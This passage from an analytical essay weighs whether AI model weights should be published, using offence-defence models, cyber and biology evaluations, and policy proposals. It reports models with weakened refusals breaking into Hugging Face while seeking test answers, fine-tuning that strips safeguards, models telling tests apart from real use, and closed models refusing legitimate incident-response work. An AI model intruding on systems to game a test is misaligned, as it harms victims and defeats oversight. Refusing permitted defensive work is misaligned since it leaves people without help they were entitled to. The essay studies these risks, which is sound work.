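| Attacker only, good model | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Both sides, good model | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Attacker only, excellent model | 90 | 10 | 81 |
| Both sides, excellent model | 90 | 90 | 9 |

When both sides get the good model, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to 25, because two random searches often find different flaws. When both get the excellent model, the number falls back to 9, because the defender now misses very little. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where attackers gain first and defenders gain later.

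The table also shows how much an attacker gains from being the only one with a model. Giving the defender access too removes 20 zero-days for the good model and 72 for the excellent one. By this formula, a tool that would be safe if everyone had it could be extremely dangerous if only an attacker did.

The main objection is that real software may have too many flaws for defenders ever to catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so fixing those flaws hardly reduces the attackers' supply. Under the formula, if a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 50, the attacker still has 49.75 zero-days on average. Equal improvements help the defender only once each side can find more than half of all the flaws. When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, the best study of the question supported Rescorla, though they did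 not consider it conclusive.

The formula also leaves out repair time and assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two searches are independent. If similar tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. This benefit might be smaller with an unusual secret model, which could find different flaws, just as equally accurate image classifiers made different mistakes in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

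In some fields, defenders may never start to gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the attacker to keep benefiting as both sides fire more missiles in an attack on a ship. Some interceptors always miss, and a ship can hardly surround itself with a solid wall of them.

### Why AI research may differ from software flaws

Even if attackers and defenders learn the same thing, defenders may be unable to act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security, where researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this practice works because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely,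 and many computers install it automatically.

Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its locks. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. Criminals have also used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to exploit many such habits. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, though they did not count benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

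Developers who published similar models disagreed. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. The team argued that malicious actors would easily build their own models, that defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy gives little protection. Two students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 to show how easily an attacker could do the same.

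This objection is weaker when a model is hard to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery. An unreproducible model would be similar. Publishing it would help attackers who could never have made it, but it would also help defenders, who couldn't have made it either. If one attacker already has the model, publication would give that attacker nothing new. It would end the private lead and help defenders, but it would also help every other attacker.

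The contrast with software flaws has also weakened since 2020, because AI models are now good at breaking into computer systems, and the usual remedy for that is a patch. The contrast remains strong for fraud and disinformation.

### Cheap destruction

Some technologies might favour attack so strongly that it would be a disaster if many people had them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, and some of the many people who could then destroy a city would do it.

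Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing and global governance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

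The nuclear example depends on how many people have the technology. If 100 million people could each destroy a city and one in a million wanted to, about 100 people would try. If only one randomly chosen person could do it, the chance that this person wanted to would be one in a million. Bostrom's argument is therefore mostly about capabilities that spread widely, and it supports restricting publication more directly than premise 4.

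The exception is a weapon that could cause a catastrophe with a single use. Bostrom imagines a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after one release. One malicious group with a private lead would then be as dangerous as many groups with a weaker weapon.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the draws aren't blind. Inventions build on earlier ones, so researchers could map which lines of research lead to danger and act before anyone reaches it. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. He also argues that the number of people who want mass destruction can change, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies increase it.

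Such a map would be most useful for dangers that specialists already recognise, like engineered pathogens. A skill that one AI model acquired by luck would be harder to foresee, though researchers might anticipate the skill without knowing who would get it first.

### The value of surprise

Secrecy itself helps attackers, because defenders can't prepare for a capability they don't know exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion can be used to quantify this advantage. In their example, a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and each defending unit can stop two attacking units.

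Suppose each side has three units. A defender who doesn't know where the attack will come spreads them evenly over ten points, with 0.3 of a unit at each. The attacker sends one unit to each of three points. The defender stops 0.6 of a unit at each of those three, so 1.2 units get through. If the defender had known which three points to guard, none would have got through.

The Allies created this kind of uncertainty before the 1944 Normandy landings with a long disinformation campaign, so the German army had to spread its forces over many possible landing sites.

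When an AI model is kept secret, defenders may not know the target or what kind of attack has become easier, so they can't tell which weaknesses to repair first. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a warning helps most when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. For example, people who run a particular kind of industrial controller would benefit a lot from a public announcement that a model could break into it, but they would learn nothing new from a warning that AI can write convincing spam.

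Defenders could still prepare for a secret model if its abilities were close to what they already expected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the cyber skills of the latest models follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. But AISI's measurements suggest that progress is harder to forecast than this implies. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

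Over five months, task length would grow by about 54% under the first estimate and slightly more than double under the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI specialises in this work and tested Mythos Preview before its release, so a hidden model could surprise less-informed defenders even more.

However, many defences work without knowing what model the attacker has. A patch closes a flaw to human intruders, public models and secret models. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence without knowing who or what designed it. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logging, and pointed to a government scheme that helps organisations put these in place. These precautions help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

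This reply is strongest for known weaknesses. Defenders can't patch a flaw they haven't found, and a DNA supplier has to know what to look for. An attacker who can study a defence may also learn to get round it. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised as fake, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. General precautions therefore limit what an attacker can do with a secret model, but how much they help depends on the field.

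### Breaking into computer systems

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview give some idea of what an attacker with a private lead could do. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the model's results on the 32-step simulated attack that AISI later used to test GLM-5.2. The attack runs from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a holder with more computing power might get better results from it.

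In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be due to luck. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before. Some outside tests used the earlier version, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities. A company can therefore improve a model considerably without announcing a new one, and defenders may have outdated information even about a model they have heard of.

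The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because the model already had access, nobody was trying to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests measured only attack, so they can't show whether the same model would have helped defenders more than attackers.

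Attackers had already used AI against real organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work in these attacks, and the group broke into a few of its targets.

This group did not have a private lead, because Anthropic was selling Claude to the public. The group did not have Claude's weights either, so Anthropic could detect the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims. If the group had run a secret model on its own machines, the victims would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

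Defenders, including the companies with early access to Mythos Preview, can use the same skills to find flaws in their own software. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in doing so with recent models. But someone still has to write a patch for each flaw, and the people who use the software have to install it. A website operator can do this almost at once, but equipment that someone has to replace by hand can take far longer to fix, and attackers can look for the machines that are still unpatched.

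In computer security, premise 4 is therefore plausible for a limited time. An attacker with the only copy of an excellent model could exploit flaws that nobody else knew about. But each attack would give the victim a chance to discover the flaw, and the software's maker could then protect many other users by releasing a patch. The attacker's advantage would also shrink as defenders got similar models, although organisations that were slow to install patches would benefit less. Even with a short lead, an attacker could do great damage by targeting widely used software before anyone knew it needed a patch.

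### Biological attacks

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. If an AI model helped people make dangerous pathogens, a health authority with the same model might be hardly any safer. Biological attackers might therefore have an advantage over defenders even if everyone had the model.

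It is less clear how much AI models help with the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and no human guidance beyond safety training. All of them could search the internet, but only half could use AI, namely the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

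The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI hindered them. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

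Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than double the chance of success. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

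The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed rate without AI was much lower, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants were also beginners, with four hours of training in using AI. An experienced biologist might get more from the same model by asking better questions and recognising wrong answers. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, so they did not test whether AI helps people obtain them.

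The trial also cannot show what later models can do. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models specialised in biology make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and people could connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. A secret model more capable than the current public ones would differ even more from the models they tested.

Controls on materials could work whichever model an attacker uses. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply made-to-order DNA, rather than letting everybody buy a machine to make it at home. Suppliers that checked their customers and orders could stop an attack at a stage the trial left out. Nearly all suppliers would have to take part, though, and a better model might help an attacker disguise an order.

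Premise 4 matters less in biology than in computer security, because defenders with the same model might still lack a vaccine. If a model gave enough help to cause a serious outbreak, publishing it could be worse than leaving it with one malicious group, since more people could use it. But a private lead could be disastrous if one group was able and willing to release a pathogen. Secrecy would also delay stricter checks on materials until after the attack.

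## The case for restricting public release

Suppose an honest developer finds an exceptional model by luck and has to decide whether to publish the weights. The case for withholding them starts from marginal risk, the danger that publication adds to what people can already do. If gangs would carry out 12 successful attacks a year with the published model and 10 without it, the marginal risk is two attacks a year.

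### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating how much risk open-weight models add. An analyst names the threat (who would do what harm, and how), describes how much of that harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, asks how easily people could build new defences, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

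Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. The first was finding software flaws automatically. Attackers have long had other tools for this, and defenders can use the same tools or pay outsiders to report flaws. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open-weight models, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion about the second kind, fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person and run the model on a phone, and good defences seemed hard to find.

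In judging software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the offence–defence balance wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Models that can take over a simulated company network cast doubt on the assumption about the balance. If a gang had a secret model better than anyone else's, defenders would no longer have better access to the best tools.

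The steps also work for an imagined model with no equivalent. A small firm that writes software for water companies fine-tunes a public model and happens to get one that breaks into 40 of 100 pump controllers in a test. The best other model, open or closed, breaks into five.

| Step | Answer for the imagined model |
|---|---|
| Threat | Extortion gangs stop the pumps and demand money |
| Existing risk | Gangs succeed against about two water companies a year |
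| Existing defences | Separate networks, manual controls, and updates for newer equipment |
| Added risk | The model breaks into 35 more test controllers than its best rival |
| New defences | Manufacturers can repair the flaws, but replacing old controllers takes three years |
| Uncertainty | Real controllers may differ from the test ones, and a rival may soon build an equivalent |

The figure of 35 controllers measures capability rather than harm. To estimate the number of extra attacks, the firm would also have to know how many gangs could run the model and how many real controllers they could reach. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Those studies alone couldn't show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though the missing steps don't make them wrong.

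Even a complete analysis doesn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. The water companies might want the firm's model badly, because it would show them which controllers to replace first.

### When nobody else has an equivalent

If nobody ever matches a model, withholding it prevents the harm it could cause for as long as the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Irreproducibility therefore weakens the common objection that somebody else will soon publish a model just as good. The objection has more force when a rival is going to publish an equivalent in, say, four months, because withholding the model then delays the harm only by that long.

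A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let m be the extra harm that publication would cause each month, and q the chance each month that someone else publishes an equivalent. The average wait for an equivalent is then 1/q months, so

expected harm avoided by withholding = m / q

If m is $10 million, withholding the model avoids an average of $40 million of harm when q is 25% and $500 million when q is 2%. The formula assumes that m and q stay constant, but m would probably fall as water companies replaced their old controllers.

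Deletion would also be more effective than it is for a reproducible model, which someone else can make again. If the firm destroyed its only copy and nobody could find such a model again, the capability would be gone. Once the model is published, anyone can copy it, even if nobody could make it again.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer that publishes the GLM models. They recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models. Releases that equal those models would need standard tests, and much weaker ones only light checks. Where a model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, they consider the added risk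 minimal.

These levels depend on what exists at the time of release, while the formula also depends on what others will make later. A model that rivals will overtake in three weeks could receive the same checks as one they won't match for ten years, although withholding the second would achieve far more.

The chance that another developer will publicly release a comparable model is probably rarely small, because rivals only have to match what the withheld model can do, and public models have usually caught up within months. The firm can't observe this chance either, since it doesn't know what other developers are about to publish and may think its model is more unusual than it is. Withholding also fails if someone steals the model file.

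Irreproducibility also increases what the public loses when a model is withheld. If publication would bring benefits worth b each month, such as flaws that water companies find and repair, withholding forfeits b/q on average, so the net value of withholding is (m − b)/q. A smaller q increases the magnitude of this value but doesn't change its sign. A developer therefore has to show that releasing a model would do more harm than good before irreproducibility becomes a reason to withhold it.

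### Release cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to recall it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

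A developer can't undo the public release of a model, so waiting keeps both options available. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that a year of use through the developer's own service would reveal. A developer that waits gives up a year of the benefits of openness in 95% of cases and avoids a permanent harm in the other 5%. Waiting is worthwhile if the permanent harm would be more than 19 times as large as the benefits lost by waiting, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19.

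Supporters of publication can reply that a permanent release doesn't mean a permanent danger. This is convincing for skills in which attackers and defenders compete. People can still download models from 2023, for example, but an intruder would hardly choose one now, and defenders have better tools than they had then. The reply is weaker in biology, where an old model that gives enough help to make a pathogen remains just as helpful after better models appear. It is also weaker for an unreproducible model, whose special skill might not go out of date for years.

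### Removing safeguards and avoiding detection

The developer of a closed model can use filters to block dangerous requests and answers, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without filters. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Tse and colleagues point out that a small number of harmful examples can undo this training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. Once one skilled team has done this, it can post the altered model online for people who couldn't have altered it themselves.

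People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards, according to a count by Casper and colleagues. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These findings are evidence of actual harm, but they don't show how much a language model would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

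Developers can't see how people use a model on their own machines, so they can't detect misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic did both in response to the hacking campaign it reported in November 2025. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because fewer safeguards keep its capabilities from causing harm.

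The safeguards on closed models are imperfect too. Users find prompts that get round them, and some companies' fine-tuning services have let customers weaken a model's refusals. Monitoring has limits because legitimate and malicious requests can look the same. A programmer checking a company's software and a criminal planning to break into it may both ask a model to find its flaws. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed release is automatically safer. The protection a developer loses by publishing weights depends on how well its safeguards work, which outsiders usually can't measure.

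### Small increases that add up

A series of releases can become dangerous even if each one adds little. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises gangs' chance of success by no more than two percentage points above what existing models allow. If the chance starts at 5%, ten releases that each comply with the rule could raise it to 25%.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how small marginal risks from successive releases could accumulate until someone inadvertently releases an unacceptably dangerous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. The paper also objects to treating closed models as an equivalent baseline, because their developers can withdraw them quickly.

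Older industries often use fixed limits on risk. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. These limits don't rise when somebody builds another plant. Many AI organisations instead measure how much risk a model adds to a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they have no shared baseline. Two companies could assess the same model and reach different conclusions just because they used different baselines.

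Marginal risk still correctly measures the effect of withholding a single model. If nine models are already public, withholding the tenth prevents an increase of only two points, however much risk the other nine have added. Under a fixed limit, a developer might have to withhold a model that adds almost no risk, while everyone continues to use the models that reached the limit first. A fixed limit therefore works best if it binds all developers before their models reach it.

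This argument doesn't depend on premise 1. It applies most clearly to reproducible models, where several developers have similar capabilities and each can say that the others have published something similar. An unreproducible model far ahead of the rest would immediately fail the two-point rule. But if its developer published it anyway, it would become the new baseline, and rivals could then release anything up to that level without appearing to add risk.

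### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate these risks by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked. The training data included public and in-house biology questions, along with laboratory instructions in which the model had to find mistakes inserted by o3.

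They compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that complied with dangerous requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run further tests, on which the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

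The cybersecurity training achieved less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on harder ones meant for professionals. Its score rose by too little to rule out chance and stayed below o3's. None of the models they tested completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools, or giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of cybersecurity knowledge.

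They also estimated what an attacker could gain by repeating failed attempts. The model would need about 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. A well-equipped attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's safety rules define a capability level called "High", which a model reaches in biology by giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiment and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings supported release,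 the second because it suggested that the model would add little to what was already public.

OpenAI was judging its own product, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about its finding that gpt-oss posed a small marginal risk. But the rival models had not undergone hostile fine-tuning, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so the finding is more credible. Wallace and colleagues still described their results as noisy. They also advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High without any single large step.

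### Improvements that tests miss

A test like OpenAI's estimates what one skilled team can get out of a model with current methods. After release, many other people can work on the same weights for years, and some of them may, by luck, get more out of the model than that team did.

Suppose one fine-tuning run in 200 produces a dangerous improvement. A developer that makes a single run has a 99.5% chance of missing it. The developer would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 600 outside groups later make one run each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is also 95%, and a group that finds it may not tell anyone.

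A developer could account for chance in its tests by testing thousands of random variants of the model, each of which takes much less compute to make than a fine-tuned one. If none of 3,000 variants were dangerous, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would be. But if the true rate were one in 2,000, an attacker who tried 10,000 variants would expect to find five dangerous ones. The attacker might also be looking for a skill that the developer hadn't thought to test for.

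Some later improvements will come from better methods instead of luck. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training material was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used fairly simple tools and did not train the model further on a large body of text, which was part of how Cursor improved Kimi K2.5. Few attackers could afford such training now, but methods tend to get cheaper.

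David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang quotes him to argue that developers of open-weight models need to describe likely attackers more precisely before they test. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not appear during testing.

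A margin of safety could cover some of this uncertainty. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50, and outsiders have raised the scores of similar models by up to 20 points after release, the developer could decline to publish anything that scores above 30. The margin would protect against ordinary progress in fine-tuning better than against rare luck, because nobody has enough examples of such luck to know how large the margin should be.

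The experiments on chance are somewhat reassuring about weaker models, because random changes and light fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities a model already had. An attacker who can't get a new model can also search for improvements in public ones. Withholding weights because of what others might discover in them is therefore most reasonable when the model is already close to a dangerous level of ability and clearly better than the public alternatives.

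### Who wants restrictions, and how strict

Supporters of restriction mostly want conditions on release rather than a complete ban. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, propose that developers open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. They object mainly that, at present, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

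Özcan and colleagues' proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes it stricter than a rule that blocks only models with proven dangers. If Krueger is right about the limits of testing, requiring proof of safety would block every capable model. They ask instead for credible evidence, a lower standard, but a regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, because the risk remains broadly acceptable even if someone alters the model maliciously. The developer should release a yellow model gradually or with restrictions. If a model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as biological attack, the developer should suspend the release and reassess it. The proposal is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it publishes frontier model weights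 and would have to accept the delays.

In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. American officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies had just signed a letter supporting open weights, and some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei argued that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, because malicious actors are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

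Amodei asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He thought the tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China might take part because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. The statement gives no figure for "sufficiently capable" and doesn't specify what result should stop a release, though both would determine how restrictive the policy was in practice.

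Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also reported. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

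According to Hindustan Times' summary, he believes open-weight models with dangerous capabilities are inherently riskier. The statement more cautiously describes the risk as potentially higher, because developers can't easily monitor or safeguard such models and can't withdraw them, and it leaves the question of whether a given model is too dangerous to testing. Anthropic sells closed models, so critics may suspect it would benefit from tests that are harder for open-weight developers to pass. That is a reason to examine how the tests are designed, but it doesn't answer the argument about biology.

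Amodei worried less about misuse of published models than about an authoritarian government building models stronger than America's. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. Limits on publication wouldn't affect such a model. To counter that danger, he mainly proposed ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation.

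## The case against restricting public release

Amodei's example of a model trained in secret suggests a logical problem with the case for restriction. A limit on publication affects only developers who would otherwise publish, and the group in that example already complies with any release rule a government could write because it does not release its model.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not depend on published weights either. OpenAI (2026) said that the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release, and that it had weakened their usual refusals for a security test. A ban on publishing weights would not have applied to either model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that oversight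 has to extend beyond pre-release testing and cover models that companies use internally.

Release limits could still hinder a secretive group by depriving it of public models to improve, but they would apply only to future models. People already have copies of the existing ones. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites one company's figure of 22 million downloads in 30 days for models with no safety layer. That figure may overstate the number of users, since one automated system can download the same file many times, but no authority could track down all those copies.

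The benefit of a ban would therefore build up slowly. If every country stopped the publication of new weights tomorrow, the group could still start from today's best public model, and at first it would lose almost nothing. If the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete kept doubling every 5.7 months, the rate Lyptus measured, leading models would handle tasks about 18 times as long after two years. Starting from the old model would then be a real handicap, since cheap changes mostly bring out abilities a model already has, unless the group could steal a newer closed model.

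### When publication would help defenders

Irreproducibility can also be a reason to release a model publicly. If nobody can make the model again, defenders can't get it by spending more or waiting longer. They need a copy of the file, which publication would give them.

This doesn't help in the opening case, because the intruders have the only copy and won't publish it. It applies when an honest holder also has a copy. Suppose a small firm finds an exceptional model by luck and a gang steals the file. The firm can keep the model private, publish it, or give it only to defenders.

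Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for zero-days lets us compare these choices. In the same invented system with 100 flaws, a searcher finds 10 without a model, 50 with a good one and 90 with an excellent one. Suppose two other gangs would also attack the system but don't have the model. The table shows the average total number of zero-days the three gangs hold, counting a flaw once for each gang that knows it.

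| The firm's choice after the theft | Good model | Excellent model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model private | 63 | 99 |
| Publish it | 75 | 27 |
| Give it only to defenders | 35 | 11 |

Publishing the excellent model sharply reduces the total number of zero-days the gangs hold. The thieves' count falls from 81 to 9 because the defenders find nearly everything, and each of the other gangs has 9 either way. Publishing the good model raises the total, because the thieves lose 20 zero-days but each of the other gangs gains 16.

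Publication looks even worse without the theft. The three gangs would have 27 zero-days between them without publication. Publishing the good model would raise this to 75, and publishing the excellent one would leave it at 27. So publication is most useful as a leveller when an attacker already has the model and the model is strong enough for defenders to find most of the flaws. Otherwise, it may just help more attackers.

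Even these figures overstate the benefits of publication, because they are based on the assumption that defenders search as hard as the gangs and repair every flaw immediately. If replacing old equipment takes three years, all three gangs can use the published model in the meantime. Biology has no equivalent of a patch, so publication there would mainly add attackers.

Giving the model only to defenders does better than publication in both columns, so anyone who wants to publish has to explain why the holder can't reach the defenders without publishing. A short list of recipients may be enough, because a few software makers can protect millions of users by issuing patches, but not if thousands of organisations have to examine systems they built themselves. Each additional recipient also makes another leak more likely. The firm could at least announce what the stolen model can do, which would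 deprive the gang of surprise without giving anyone else the weights.

### Models that defenders control

Defenders may need a model on their own machines even when they can pay to use a better one. Hugging Face described such a case in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible for the intrusion. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the activity.

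Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried frontier models through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own equipment and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attack data, or the credentials mentioned in it, left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

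Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) points out that his business depends on open models and that he had opposed restrictions before. In a more restrained statement, the company wrote that the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run before an incident.

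Following that advice requires a capable open-weight model, but not the best model in existence. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was at least four months behind the leading closed models, yet it could analyse an intrusion carried out partly by a stronger, unreleased model. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous weights might have left GLM-5.2 available.

The case also counts somewhat against premise 4, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without having the intruder's model. But it did so only after the intruder had reached internal data and credentials. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test, whereas an attacker trying to do damage might have done a lot in one weekend.

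Closed developers can loosen their safeguards for defenders. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access after the incident. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered approved security teams a level of access that covers incident response. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is a long time for a company that applies only after intruders have got in. Anthropic also generally requires data retention and can withdraw access if it sees policy violations. A team with its own copy of a model avoids both the wait and these conditions.

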